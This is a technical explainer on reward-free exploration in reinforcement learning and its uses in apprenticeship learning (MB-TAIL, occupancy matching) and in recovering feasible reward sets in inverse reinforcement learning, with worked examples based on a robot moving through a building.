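This is a good reason to want the stronger guarantee, but dependence on the data does not by itself make it necessary. A guarantee for a list of rewards covers every entry at once, so the learner can switch between entries as often as it likes, for any reason, as long as every guess is on the list. Whether the stronger guarantee is needed depends on how many rewards the learner could arrive at.

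That number can be manageable even if the rewards form a continuum. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k known features with values between 0 and 1, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving example, and that the weights lie between −1 and 1 and stay the same throughout an episode. Rounding each weight to one of Hk/ε evenly spaced values changes the reward by at most ε/H per step, and any policy's value by at most ε. With three features, the robot has to prepare for 60³ = 216,000 rewards, whose logarithm is about 12. That logarithm is only modestly smaller than S = 20, but it would be the same in a building with 2,000 rooms.

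Lazzati and colleagues do not claim this reduction. Their method runs RF-Express even when the rewards are linear in known features, so their bound on interactions still includes the factor S. They also let the weights differ at every step, which multiplies the number of weights by H and makes the rounding argument less useful.

A learner that computes its reward from the demonstrations alone can avoid the extra exploration needed to prepare for every reward. For example, if it assigns a reward of 1 wherever the expert went and 0 elsewhere, the reward is fixed before the first exploration episode. Known-reward exploration is then enough, though the reward may not be a good one.

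Restricting the rewards is not always enough for apprenticeship learners, however, because they often need to predict the value of policies they computed earlier from the same data, and the number of possible policies is enormous. Suppose a single fixed reward is 1 for one action in each room and 0 for another. A policy can produce any pattern of zeros and ones across the rooms by choosing one of these actions in each. Predicting the value of every policy under this one reward is therefore as hard as predicting the average for every pattern the adversary might choose. A guarantee that the learner can plan for each reward on a list does not ensure that it can make all these predictions.

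Fresh data would solve the problem. The learner could measure a policy's value by running it for about H²/ε² episodes, or 400 for the robot. But it would have to go back to the environment after the exploration stage or set aside some of its data beforehand.

A learner that must accept any function of the state and action as a reward has good reason to use reward-free exploration. If its designer commits to describing the reward with a few features, much of that exploration may be unnecessary. The lower bounds apply to preparing for every reward, not to apprenticeship learning itself, which behavioural cloning can do without any interaction if it has enough demonstrations. However, Lazzati and colleagues prove that testing arbitrary candidate rewards against an expert requires the full amount of reward-free exploration.

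### When states share features

In large environments, even a single factor of S is too much. A common way to remove it is to assume that states and actions have d known features, written as a vector φ(s, a), and that these features determine the transitions linearly:

P(s′ | s, a, h) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′, h), and r(s, a, h) = φ(s, a) · θ(h).

An environment of this kind is called a linear Markov decision process, and its vectors μ and θ are unknown. If the features are nonnegative and add up to 1, the next state after each action is drawn from a mixture of d basic distributions, weighted by the features. What the robot learns in one room applies to every room with similar features, so there can be infinitely many rooms. The enumerated environments discussed so far are the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA.

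*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives a reward-free algorithm for this setting that needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes. In each episode, the algorithm sets a reward that is larger for actions whose features point in directions with little data, then follows a policy designed to collect this reward.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced this to about d²H⁵/ε² by sorting feature directions according to how easily the learner can reach them. The learner collects less data on directions that are hard to reach, for the same reason that Jin and colleagues could ignore insignificant states. The bound also has a second term of about d^(9/2)H⁶/ε. With 5 features and 10 steps, this term is smaller than the first only if ε is below about 1/560.

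Wagenmaker and colleagues also proved that a learner given its reward from the start needs at least about d²H²/ε² episodes. The number of episodes needed therefore depends on d and ε in the same way whether or not the reward is known in advance. The bounds for the two cases still differ by a factor of H³, so preparing for every reward could still require more episodes.

An example shows where the d² for a known reward comes from. Each action sets d switches, and the only reward is 1 for reaching a certain room. Each switch has a right position, which raises the chance of reaching the room by about ε/d, and a wrong one, which lowers it by as much. Setting a fixed fraction of the switches wrong lowers that chance by a fixed fraction of ε, so the robot has to learn most of them. Every episode tests all the switches at once, but its outcome is a single success or failure, and detecting a shift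 of ε/d in a success rate takes about d²/ε² episodes. If the room gives the reward at each of H remaining steps, the robot must detect shifts H times smaller, which adds the factor of H².

The extra exploration needed to prepare for every reward thus disappears largely because a known reward has become harder to plan for. In this example, the robot has 2^d actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that knowing the reward gives no advantage in directing exploration, but their conclusion concerns the worst case over all linear environments. The factor S remains in small environments with few actions. The general bound is also far too high in those environments. For the robot's building, where d = 80, d²H⁵/ε² is about 2.6 billion episodes, or 400 times what RF-Express needs.

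"Every reward" also has a narrower meaning here than before, because the guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. If the expert cares about something the features leave out, the learner may not be able to plan for the true reward, however long it explores.

The features must describe the transitions too. Wang and colleagues considered a weaker assumption, under which only the optimal values of actions are linear in the features. In environments without randomness, a learner that knows its reward then needs a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the problem, but without a reward any algorithm needs exponentially many in the worst case. This is because the features summarise only values, which are undefined until a reward is specified. The number of samples becomes polynomial again if the learner has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state directly.

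## How does apprenticeship learning use reward-free exploration?

An apprenticeship learner that comes close to the expert's occupancy comes close to the expert's value, whatever the true reward is. To do this, it needs to know where the expert goes and where its own candidate policies would go. Xu and colleagues estimate the first from the demonstrations and the second from a model that the learner builds by reward-free exploration. They call their procedure a meta-algorithm because it leaves open which method carries out each step:

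1. Explore without a reward and learn a model of the transitions.
2. Estimate the expert's occupancy.
3. Find the policy whose occupancy in the learned model is closest to that estimate.

The distance in the third step is the ℓ1 norm of the difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all states, actions and time steps. This step needs no new episodes, because the learner computes the occupancy of every candidate policy from the model.

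### How the errors add up

Four occupancies appear in the argument. The expert's true occupancy is dᴱ, and the learner's estimate of it is d̃. A policy π has occupancy d(π) in the real environment and d̂(π) in the learned model. Write ‖x‖ for the sum of the absolute values of x. Each step of the meta-algorithm then contributes one error:

- ε_RFE comes from exploration, and is the error that uniform policy evaluation allows in the model's predicted values.
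- ε_EST comes from estimating the expert, so that ‖d̃ − dᴱ‖ ≤ ε_EST.
- ε_OPT comes from the search. The policy π̄ that the learner settles on is at most ε_OPT further from d̃, in the model, than the closest policy.

In Proposition 1, Xu and colleagues bound the imitation gap of π̄ by 2ε_EST + 2ε_RFE + ε_OPT. If exploration fails with probability at most δ_RFE and estimation with probability at most δ_EST, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ_RFE − δ_EST.

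The proof first turns a statement about values into one about occupancies. For any list of numbers x, the sum of absolute values equals the largest possible Σ w · x when each weight w lies between −1 and 1. The best choice is a weight of 1 where x is positive and −1 where it is negative. Apply this to the difference between a policy's two occupancies and read the weights as a reward:

Apprenticeship learning can use the model learned through reward-free exploration to estimate how often a policy π visits each state and action. Let d(π) be the policy's true occupancy measure and V(π, w) its value under reward weights w, with d̂(π) and V̂(π, w) the estimates from the learned model. Reward-free exploration makes the value estimates accurate to within ε_RFE for every allowed w, so the same bound applies to the error in the occupancy measure:

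‖d̂(π) − d(π)‖ = max over w of Σ w · (d̂(π) − d(π)) = max over w of [V̂(π, w) − V(π, w)] ≤ ε_RFE.

A model that predicts every value under every reward therefore predicts which states every policy visits. The maximising w plays the same role as the adversary who chose rewards after seeing the robot's records. The rewards here run from −1 to 1, which RF-Express's guarantee covers. If the guarantee covered only rewards from 0 to 1, the bound would double.

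The rest of the proof compares π̄ with the expert's own policy πᴱ, one link at a time. Let r be the true reward.

1. The model's prediction for π̄ is off by at most ε_RFE, so the imitation gap is at most V(πᴱ, r) − V̂(π̄, r) + ε_RFE.
2. Rewards are at most 1, so V(πᴱ, r) − V̂(π̄, r) ≤ ‖dᴱ − d̂(π̄)‖. By the triangle inequality, this is at most ‖dᴱ − d̃‖ + ‖d̃ − d̂(π̄)‖, and the first part is at most ε_EST.
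3. The expert's policy is one of the candidates in the search, so π̄ can't be much worse than it: ‖d̃ − d̂(π̄)‖ ≤ ‖d̃ − d̂(πᴱ)‖ + ε_OPT.
4. By the triangle inequality again, ‖d̃ − d̂(πᴱ)‖ ≤ ‖d̃ − dᴱ‖ + ‖dᴱ − d̂(πᴱ)‖ ≤ ε_EST + ε_RFE.

Adding the four lines gives the bound. The third line is central. The learner doesn't have the expert's policy, but some policy matches the estimate well, so the learner searches until it finds one that matches about as well.

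The proof requires the model's predictions to be accurate for both πᴱ, which the learner has never seen in full, and π̄, which the learner chose using the same model, so good planning under each reward would not be enough.

For the robot, the total must stay within ε = 0.5. Setting all three errors to 0.1 works, because 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. In *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions (Supplementary Material)*, Xu and colleagues instead set ε_RFE and ε_EST to ε/16 each and ε_OPT to 3ε/4, which here means 0.031, 0.031 and 0.375. This split is convenient for the proof, but it makes the robot collect more data than necessary, because reducing the search error takes only computing time while reducing the other two takes data. If the search were nearly exact, ε_RFE could be ε/4, and since exploration grows as 1/ε_RFE², the robot would need a sixteenth as many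 exploration episodes, a difference that doesn't appear in rates that omit constants.

The bound is also twice as large as it needs to be for rewards between 0 and 1. The expert's and the learner's true occupancies each add up to 1 at each step, so half of the total difference between them comes from where the expert goes more often, and half from where the learner does. Only the first half can make the learner's reward lower than the expert's.

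### Why counting the expert's visits is not enough

The obvious way to estimate the expert's occupancy is to count demonstrations. If 30 of 100 show the robot in the kitchen going left at step 4, the estimate is 0.3. A deterministic expert uses at most one action per room at each step, so the learner estimates a distribution over S rooms for each step. With m demonstrations, the total error is about √(S/m) per step and H√(S/m) over the episode. Reducing the error over the episode to ε takes about H²S/ε² demonstrations.

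For the robot this is 8,000, twice what behavioural cloning needs. The ratio is 1/ε, so it grows as the learner aims for more accuracy. An apprentice that counted visits could therefore have a weaker guarantee than behavioural cloning, which ignores the transitions, even if it knew the transitions perfectly.

Noise in the counts is harmful because a policy that makes mistakes can match them as closely as the correct policy does. Suppose that half of all episodes pass through the kitchen at some step, whatever the robot does, but by chance only 45% of the demonstrations do. A policy that always takes the expert's action there is off by 0.05. A policy that takes a wrong action in a tenth of its visits matches the 0.45 for the expert's action exactly, but is off by 0.05 on the wrong action. The total error is the same, so the search could return either policy.

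*Nearly Minimax Optimal Adversarial Imitation Learning with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, shows this effect in a simulated environment called Standard Imitation. The agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode and earns 1 at each step for taking the expert's action. With 500 equally likely starting states and known transitions, the imitation gap of three methods that count visits shrank only as 1/√m, while behavioural cloning improved much faster.

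### Splitting the demonstrations

Xu and colleagues' full algorithm, MB-TAIL (model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning), uses a better estimate. It counts the expert's visits only where it has no alternative and measures the rest by running its own episodes.

The estimate depends on which paths the demonstrations cover. Take a random half of the demonstrations. A path through the building is covered if this first half contains every room on the path, at the step where the path reaches it. The rooms can come from different demonstrations, so a path can be covered even if the expert never followed it from end to end. The expert's occupancy is the sum of a part from covered paths and a part from all other paths, and the learner estimates them separately:

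1. It clones the expert on the first half of the demonstrations.
2. It runs the clone in the real environment and counts visits to each combination of state, action and step. It stops counting an episode once the clone enters a room that the first half does not contain at that step.
3. In the second half of the demonstrations, it counts only the visits that come at or after the expert's first such room.
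4. It converts both counts to shares of their own episodes and adds them.

The clone can replace the expert in the second step because it takes the expert's action in every room on a covered path. The remaining randomness comes from the environment and is the same for both, so the clone follows each covered path exactly as often as the expert does. The third step needs separate demonstrations because every path in the first half is covered by definition, so counting uncovered paths there would always give zero.

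Xu, Li and Yu work through a small case with two good states, two steps and 100 demonstrations. At each step, the expert is in state 1 with probability 1% and in state 2 with probability 99%. In the demonstrations, the expert is in state 1 twice at the first step and once at the second. The first 50 demonstrations include state 1 at the first step but not at the second. The one visit to state 1 at the second step is in the other 50, so its frequency there is 1 in 50.

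| Step and state | True occupancy | Plain count | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, state 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Step 1, state 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Step 2, state 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Step 2, state 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Total error | | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Three of the four split estimates are exact because this version of the example assumes known transitions. A learner that ran the clone instead of using known transitions would get those three almost right with enough episodes. The fourth estimate is worse than the plain count because it uses half as much data. At step 2 the split estimates add up to 1.01, so they are not a probability distribution. This doesn't harm the search, but it rules out the standard error bound, so Xu and colleagues had to bound each entry separately.

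The numbers in the example could have come out differently with other demonstrations. The general advantage comes from how rare uncovered paths are. As in the analysis of cloning, the expert has a chance of at most about SH/m of meeting an unrecorded room during an episode. Call this chance q. At each step, the second half of the demonstrations has to estimate up to S small probabilities that add up to at most q. The error in an estimated probability p is about √(p/m), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these errors add up to at most √(S·q/m). Over H steps, the total is

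H · √(S · q/m) ≤ H · √(S · (SH/m)/m) = H^(3/2)S/m.

The same formula applies to plain counting, with 1 in place of q, because plain counting estimates everything from the demonstrations. In the split estimate, more demonstrations make each count more accurate and also leave less to count. The error therefore falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m, and reducing it to ε takes H^(3/2)S/ε demonstrations.

With 1,265 demonstrations, the robot's bound on q is about 16%, and the total error is 10 × √(20 × 0.16/1,265), or 0.5. A plain count of the same demonstrations would have an error of about 1.26. The split estimate also needs episodes from the clone. With n′ episodes, their error is about H√(S/n′), so reaching an error of ε takes about H²S/ε² episodes, or 8,000. Plain counting required the same number of expert demonstrations, but the robot can run the clone's episodes itself.

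Rajaraman and colleagues had conjectured that matching occupancies alone, without also copying the expert in every recorded state, would be less efficient than MIMIC-MD. Xu and colleagues showed with this result in the 2021 preprint that it is as efficient if the learner matches a good enough estimate. They also simulated the version with known transitions on a three-state environment built to be hard for imitation. Its gap grew roughly as H^(3/2) for horizons from 10 to 1,000 and shrank roughly as 1/m, so the analysis is probably tight in both H and m.

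### Searching for a policy that matches

The learner still has to find a policy that minimises ‖d̃ − d̂(π)‖. It could not try every policy even in the robot's small building, where a policy has to choose among four moves in each of 200 combinations of room and step. The fact that opened the proof also makes the search manageable. The distance is the largest value of Σ w · (d̃ − d̂(π)) over all rewards w between −1 and 1, so the learner can look for

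min over π of max over w of Σ w · (d̃ − d̂(π)).

This is a game in which one player chooses a reward to maximize the gap between the expert's performance and the policy's, and the other chooses a policy to minimize it, which is why the literature calls such methods adversarial imitation learning. The expression is linear in the reward and in the policy's occupancy, so by the minimax theorem the order of the two players doesn't matter. The learner can therefore fix a reward and then find the best policy under it, which is ordinary planning in a known model.

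Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Plan the best policy in the model for the current reward guess w.
2. Compute that policy's occupancy d̂ in the model.
3. Replace w with w + η(d̃ − d̂), where η is a small step size, and cut off any entry that leaves the range from −1 to 1.

The third step raises the reward wherever the expert goes more often than the current policy and lowers it wherever the expert goes less often. In the three-room building, suppose the expert always goes right from the hall, and that going right leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and to the laundry 20% of the time. The first guess is zero everywhere, and the planner happens to go left, which always leads to the kitchen. With η = 0.5, the next guess gives 0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left, because the expert always goes right and the policy always went left. It also gives 0.1 for the laundry and −0.1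 for the kitchen. The planner now goes right and visits each room as often as the expert does, so these parts of the guess stop changing.

The reward guesses serve only to steer the policy, and the final one is not an estimate of the expert's reward. In the example, the robot would earn 0.5 for turning right because it turned left on its first attempt, which has nothing to do with why the expert turns right.

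A small change in the reward can lead the planner to a very different policy, so the policies can swing back and forth from one round to the next. To handle this, the learner averages the occupancies of all T rounds and builds a single policy from the average. This policy takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state and step, and its occupancy in the model equals the average. A standard result on gradient methods bounds the policy's error ε_OPT by 2H√(2SA/T), plus any planning error.

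About H²SA/ε² rounds are enough, ignoring constants. With constants included, reducing ε_OPT to 0.375 for the robot takes about 455,000 rounds. No round requires a demonstration or an interaction episode, and each is quick to compute for a building this small. MIMIC-MD is harder to compute. Xu, Li and Yu report that it ran out of memory on a 128-gigabyte machine once the horizon exceeded 100.

### How much data the whole method needs

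MB-TAIL combines RF-Express, the split estimate and this search. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the amounts of data that keep the imitation gap within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes a deterministic expert, a horizon of at least 5 and ε < 1. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Data | Amount | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | H^(3/2)S/ε | about 1,265 |
| Episodes run by the clone | H²S/ε² | 8,000 |
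| Reward-free exploration episodes | H³S²A/ε² | 6.4 million |

MB-TAIL needs as many demonstrations as MIMIC-MD, although it starts without knowing the transitions. Almost all the interaction goes into learning the model, and the clone's episodes add only about 0.1%. Before the paper, the best bounds with unknown transitions were those of online apprenticeship learning, which explores while it imitates. For the robot, those bounds come to 8,000 demonstrations and 64 million episodes.

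Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound of H²S/ε does not apply to MB-TAIL, which runs millions more episodes than it has demonstrations. A different lower bound, also from Rajaraman and others, applies even to learners that know the transitions. Xu and colleagues give it as H^(3/2)/ε, so no method can improve on MB-TAIL's dependence on H or ε in the worst case. Because this bound has no factor of S, it does not by itself rule out a method that needs fewer demonstrations in buildings with many rooms.

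Under Proposition 1, a designer can replace any of the parts. For example, the designer could explore with RF-UCRL, which might be the better choice for short episodes. Exploring with Ridel and Cohen's method does not yet come with a guarantee, because they have not proved uniform policy evaluation for it.

The restriction to deterministic experts is harder to remove. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, still list MB-TAIL as a result for deterministic experts only. The split estimate works only if a single record is enough to copy the expert's action perfectly. If the expert turned left in a room 70% of the time and the first half of the demonstrations contained three visits to that room, the clone could not match that rate. It would then follow covered paths more or less often than the expert, and running it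 for more episodes would not correct the error.

### Grouping similar states

All three amounts of data grow with the number of states. Xu and colleagues extend MB-TAIL to large environments in which many states are alike. The designer supplies a rule that assigns each state to one of K groups, possibly a different rule at each step. States in the same group must have three things in common:

- Each action earns the same reward in all of them.
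- Each action has the same chance of leading to each group.
- The expert takes the same action in all of them.

The learner then treats the groups as its states. It learns how actions lead from group to group, estimates how often the expert visits each group, and searches for a policy that assigns actions to groups. K replaces S in all three amounts. In a building with 2,000 rooms, the original method needs about 126,500 demonstrations and 64 billion exploration episodes. If the rooms fall into 20 groups, the method that uses groups needs the same amounts as in the 20-room building.

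Xu and colleagues have to prove that the learner loses nothing important by treating rooms in the same group as identical. By the second condition, the groups form a smaller Markov decision process. A policy defined on groups then visits any given group as often in the smaller process as in the real building. To prove this, Xu and colleagues set a reward of 1 for being in one group at one step, much as Jin and colleagues did for single states. By the first condition, the expert's value depends only on its visits to groups.

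The learner could partly check two of the conditions. Exploration data may reveal that rooms in one group lead to different places, and demonstrations may show the expert acting differently in them. But the learner can't check the first condition because it never sees a reward. Suppose the expert avoids one of two identical bedrooms because someone is asleep there, and the designer has put both in the same group. If the demonstrations don't include the corridor where the expert turns toward the other bedroom, the learner has no reason to choose one over the other.

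Li, Zhou and Zhang's own algorithm, MB-AIL, doesn't need such groups. It chooses a transition model from any given class and also allows experts that randomise. However, it has no separate reward-free stage and uses its current reward guess to pick exploration policies.

### Simulations on two small environments

Xu and colleagues tested MB-TAIL on an environment called Reset Cliff, with 20 states, five actions and 20 steps per episode. Nineteen of the states are good and one is bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random good state, so the expert always collects 20 per episode. The other four actions earn nothing and send the agent to the bad state, where it stays without reward until the episode ends.

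All the methods received 100 demonstrations. The random draw picks one good state 82% of the time and each of the other 18 1% of the time. This is close to the worst case for cloning, because with 100 demonstrations, a state with a probability of about 1% adds the most to the chance of meeting an unrecorded state.

The experiments compared MB-TAIL with behavioural cloning, FEM, GTAL and online apprenticeship learning. MB-TAIL's imitation gap, averaged over 20 random seeds, was smaller than those of FEM and GTAL after more than 500 interaction episodes. MB-TAIL also did better than online apprenticeship learning with the same number of interactions, in a test of up to 2,000.

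Cloning is the most important comparison because it has the better guarantee of the methods that don't interact with the environment. The published paper includes it in the plot but not in the written results. In slides for a talk on the paper, Xu and colleagues say that MB-TAIL outperforms "the other methods" above 500 interactions, which would include cloning. The 2021 preprint, which used the same environment, explicitly reports that cloning did worse than the methods that match occupancies.

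Cloning's expected imitation gap in this set-up is about 8.1 out of 20. A state with probability 1% is missing from all 100 demonstrations at a given step about 37% of the time, so the agent has a 6.6% chance per step of being in an unrecorded state. The clone then picks one of five actions at random and is wrong 80% of the time, so it has about a 5.3% chance of falling off the cliff at each step. Over 20 steps, it collects about 11.9 on average.

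The structure of this environment lets a learner that matches occupancies avoid most of this loss. The demonstrations show the expert in good states until the end of the episode, and only the expert's action keeps the agent in them. Once the learner knows from exploration which actions lead to the bad state, it can work out the expert's action even in a state where it has never seen the expert. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) studies this type of environment in general and reports that cloning's gap grows with the square of the horizon until it reaches the maximum, while the gap of a method that matches occupancies "almost does not increase".

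In Standard Imitation, by contrast, the agent stays in the same state whatever action it takes, so exploration can't reveal anything about the expert's choices. In the 2021 preprint, Xu and colleagues also compared MB-TAIL, online apprenticeship learning and cloning in this environment, with 100 states, 10 steps and 400 demonstrations, and noted that cloning could do better than the methods that match occupancies. This is expected, because each state has only a 1.8% chance of being missing from the demonstrations. In a missing state, the clone loses on average 8 of the 10 units of reward available, so the expected gap is about 0.14. The 2023 paper omits this environment. Reset Cliff by itself shows that the reward-free stage can help when the consequences of a wrong action reveal that it was wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens elsewhere.

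The simulation is also weak evidence about how much exploration is needed. For an imitation gap of 1, the formula in Theorem 1 gives 16 million exploration episodes on Reset Cliff. MB-TAIL used 80% of its interactions for exploration, or at most 1,600 episodes, and the rest to run the clone. It also ran only 500 rounds of the search, for which the bound on ε_OPT is about 25, more than the total reward available. Good results with so little data suggest that the worst-case bounds are very loose for this environment.

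These results may not reflect RF-Express as originally designed. With the constants given in the supplement, even an action tried in all 1,600 episodes would have a bonus of more than 700, while the score is capped at 20. Every action would stay at the cap for the whole experiment, so RF-Express would have no basis for choosing between them. Choosing at random would not work either, since a random agent stays in the good states for ten steps about once in 10 million episodes. The code therefore presumably uses a smaller bonus. Xu and colleagues say they reduced the bonus for online apprenticeship learning because the original was too large to be practical, but they mention no such change for RF-Express. The comparison at 2,000 interactions could depend on these adjustments as much as on the difference between the two methods' guarantees.

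## How is the set of possible rewards recovered after reward-free exploration?

MB-TAIL uses its reward guesses only to guide a policy, and they don't explain the expert's behavior. To explain it, a learner can instead recover the feasible reward set. A single formula generates the whole set, given the transitions and the actions the expert would take. Reward-free exploration can supply the transitions, but the learner has to get the actions from the expert.

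### A formula for every reward that fits

Choose any number U(s, h) for each state and step, with U = 0 after the last step. Then choose any number L(s, a, h) ≥ 0 for each action that the expert never takes in state s at step h, and set L to zero for the actions it does take. Zhao and colleagues, restating a result of Ng and Russell, turn these choices into a reward:

r(s, a, h) = U(s, h) − Σ P(s′ | s, a, h) · U(s′, h + 1) − L(s, a, h).

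To see why the expert is optimal under this reward, add it up over an episode. Each step pays the U of the current state and takes away the average U of the next one, so on average everything cancels except the U of the start state s₁. The value of any policy π with occupancy d is therefore

V(π, r) = U(s₁, 1) − Σ d(s, a, h) · L(s, a, h).

U is the expert's value from each state onward, and L is the value lost by departing from the expert's policy once. The expert never takes an action with a positive L, so no policy can do better. Conversely, any reward under which the expert is optimal has such a U and L, and the formula recovers the reward from them. If U and L never exceed the number of steps left, the formula produces every feasible reward between −1 and 1, along with some feasible rewards as large as 3H.

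Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward mapping" for the rule that turns U and L into a reward. Because a learner can't write down an infinite set of rewards, it learns this rule, which it can later apply to any U and L.

Here, "optimal" means that the expert's policy is the best one from every state at every step, including states the expert would never visit. Recordings of the expert don't show what it would do in those states, so the learner needs an expert it can ask.

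### How a wrong transition becomes a wrong reward

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, a hall and a laundry, in episodes of two steps. It starts in the hall. Going left keeps it there, and going right takes it to the laundry half the time. The expert goes left. Let U be 0.5 for the hall at step 1, 1 for the laundry at step 2 and 0 for the hall at step 2. Let L be 0.1 for going right at step 1 and zero otherwise. Suppose also that in the learned model, the chance of reaching the laundry by going right is 30% instead of 50%.

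| Move at step 1 | Reward from the true transitions | Reward from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Right | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1 |

With the reward from the true transitions, going right is worth −0.1 plus a 50% chance of collecting 1 in the laundry, or 0.4. Going left is worth 0.5, so the expert is correct to go left. With the reward from the model, going right is worth 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 in the real building, so the expert is making a mistake. The learner has included a reward that doesn't belong in the set.

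In general, using the learned model P̂ in the formula changes the value of a policy by

Σ d(s, a, h) · Σ (P − P̂)(s′ | s, a, h) · U(s′, h + 1),

where the inner sum is over next states s′. In the example this is 0.2 × 1. Since U can be anything, someone could choose it to be large exactly where the model underestimates, like the adversary who picks rewards after seeing the robot's records. Recovering the whole set means being accurate for that U too.

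The error measure used with AceIRL, an earlier algorithm, can miss this kind of mistake. Zhao and colleagues show that the measure is zero whenever the learner has the expert's policy right, no matter how wrong its estimate of the transitions is.

The error in the recovered set of rewards is at most proportional to the error in the estimated transition probabilities. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) show this in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a learner that knows which actions the expert takes. If, for every action, the total error in its transition probabilities times the number of steps left is at most ρ, then every reward in the true set is within 2ρ of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa.

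That stops being true under some natural restrictions on the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the room, and both moves from the hall lead to either the kitchen or the laundry. The expert's move reaches the kitchen 50.1% of the time, and the other move 50%. The expert is then optimal if the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the laundry's. If the estimated probability for the expert's move is 49.9% instead of 50.1%, the expert is optimal only if the laundry's reward is at least as high as the kitchen's. If rewards could also depend on the move, a tiny bonus for the expert's move would make up the difference, and the sets of rewards recovered from the true and estimated probabilities would be nearly the same. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for rewards that must be the same at every step and for rewards under which the expert's action must be better than the alternatives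 by a fixed margin. A designer who restricts the rewards to reduce exploration, for example to a few features, should therefore check that the answer doesn't depend on differences too small to measure.

### Explore, ask the expert, err on the low side

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration, estimates the mapping as follows:

1. It explores without a reward to find a policy that covers all the others, using a subroutine from Li and colleagues that runs N episodes for each of the H steps.
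2. It runs the covering policy for K episodes and asks the expert for feedback at every step.
3. It discards some of the recorded transitions, which makes the rest easier to analyse.
4. It estimates the transitions by counting, lists the actions it knows the expert takes, puts both into the formula and subtracts a penalty b(s, a, h).

If μ is the occupancy of the covering policy and d is the occupancy of any other policy, the ratios d/μ add up to at most about HSA. A deterministic policy takes one action per state and step, so at most HS of its ratios are above zero, and their average is at most about A. For the robot, this means that another deterministic policy takes its actions on average at most about four times as often as the covering policy does.

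The expert can give feedback either by naming an action it would take in the robot's current room or by saying whether it might take the action the robot has just chosen. Naming actions works badly if the expert randomises and rarely takes some of its actions. In that case, Zhao and colleagues assume that the expert takes each of its actions with probability at least Δ, and the learner needs about H²SA/(Δε) extra episodes. For the robot, that is 16,000 episodes if the expert is deterministic and 1.6 million if it takes some action only 1% of the time.

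The penalty makes the estimated reward err on the low side. It is large enough to cover the error in the transition term for every U at once, so the term is never too high once the penalty is subtracted. The other possible error is missing an action that the expert takes. The learner then subtracts L for that action by mistake, which also lowers the reward. In the two-room example, a penalty of at least 0.2 would lower the reward for going right from 0.1 to −0.1 or less.

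Erring low has a useful consequence. Write r̂ for the estimate of r, πᴱ for the expert's policy and π for any other policy, and suppose that the estimate changes the expert's value by at most ε. Then

V(π, r̂) ≤ V(π, r) ≤ V(πᴱ, r) ≤ V(πᴱ, r̂) + ε.

The expert may not be exactly optimal under an estimated reward, because the penalty can be larger for the expert's actions than for others. But the expert's shortfall, which is the non-compatibility of the recovered reward, is always at most ε. The same argument applies to a learner that plans with r̂ when the true reward is r. Replacing πᴱ with the best policy for r in the chain shows that the best policy for r̂ loses at most ε under r.

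### How many episodes the guarantee takes

The guarantee holds for every U, every L and every policy at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true and estimated rewards give a policy the same remaining value to within ε at every step, averaged over the states the policy visits at that step. Because of this averaging, the learner needs no information about states it can't reach.

The same Cauchy–Schwarz calculation as for Ridel and Cohen's covering policy gives the number of episodes. After K episodes, the error in the reward for each combination of state, action and step is about H√(S/(Kμ)), where S appears because U may be chosen adversarially. The total error for any other policy is then at most about H²S√(A/K), which falls to ε when K is about H⁴S²A/ε². Zhao and colleagues prove this rate. If only a short list of choices for U and L matters, the logarithm of the list's length replaces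 one factor of S, just as exploration needs fewer episodes when the list of rewards is short.

For the robot, H⁴S²A/ε² is 64 million episodes, or 640 million questions if it asks the expert for an action at every step. Most of these questions would be redundant, because a deterministic expert always gives the same answer for a given room and step. The robot could instead ask once for each room and step, which is at most 200 questions.

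However, the theorem doesn't apply to the robot at ε = 0.5, because it requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ in the running example. At that accuracy, the formula gives about 10⁴⁸ episodes.

The condition on ε comes from the search for the covering policy. The analysis of the subroutine requires N to be at least about √(H⁹S⁷A⁷K) and at most HK. With K at 64 million, the lower limit is about 10¹⁵ and the upper limit is 640 million, so no N satisfies both. A very small ε makes K large enough that the lower limit is below the upper one and the search is short compared with the data collection.

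The proof allows a less extreme choice. Collecting more data than necessary does no harm, so the robot could leave ε at 0.5 and raise K to H⁷S⁷A⁷, where the two limits meet. The search would then take about H⁹S⁷A⁷ episodes, or 2 × 10²², by a calculation that Zhao and colleagues do not carry out. The guarantee would hold at a sensible accuracy, but the number of episodes is still absurd for a building with 20 rooms.

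Ridel and Cohen's more efficient search might solve the problem. It takes the robot about 32 million episodes, and its covering policy meets the same bound on the ratios d/μ, up to logarithmic factors and except at the combinations it rarely visits. An estimated reward can be wrong by a small multiple of H at those combinations, but no policy visits them often enough for this to add more than about ε to the error. The Cauchy–Schwarz calculation works as before for the other combinations. If this search can replace the original one, the robot needs about 96 million episodes in all, and ε doesn't have to be very small. This is an inference, because Ridel and Cohen study exploration for planning, and nobody has yet redone the analysis of the discarded data and the penalty with their policy.

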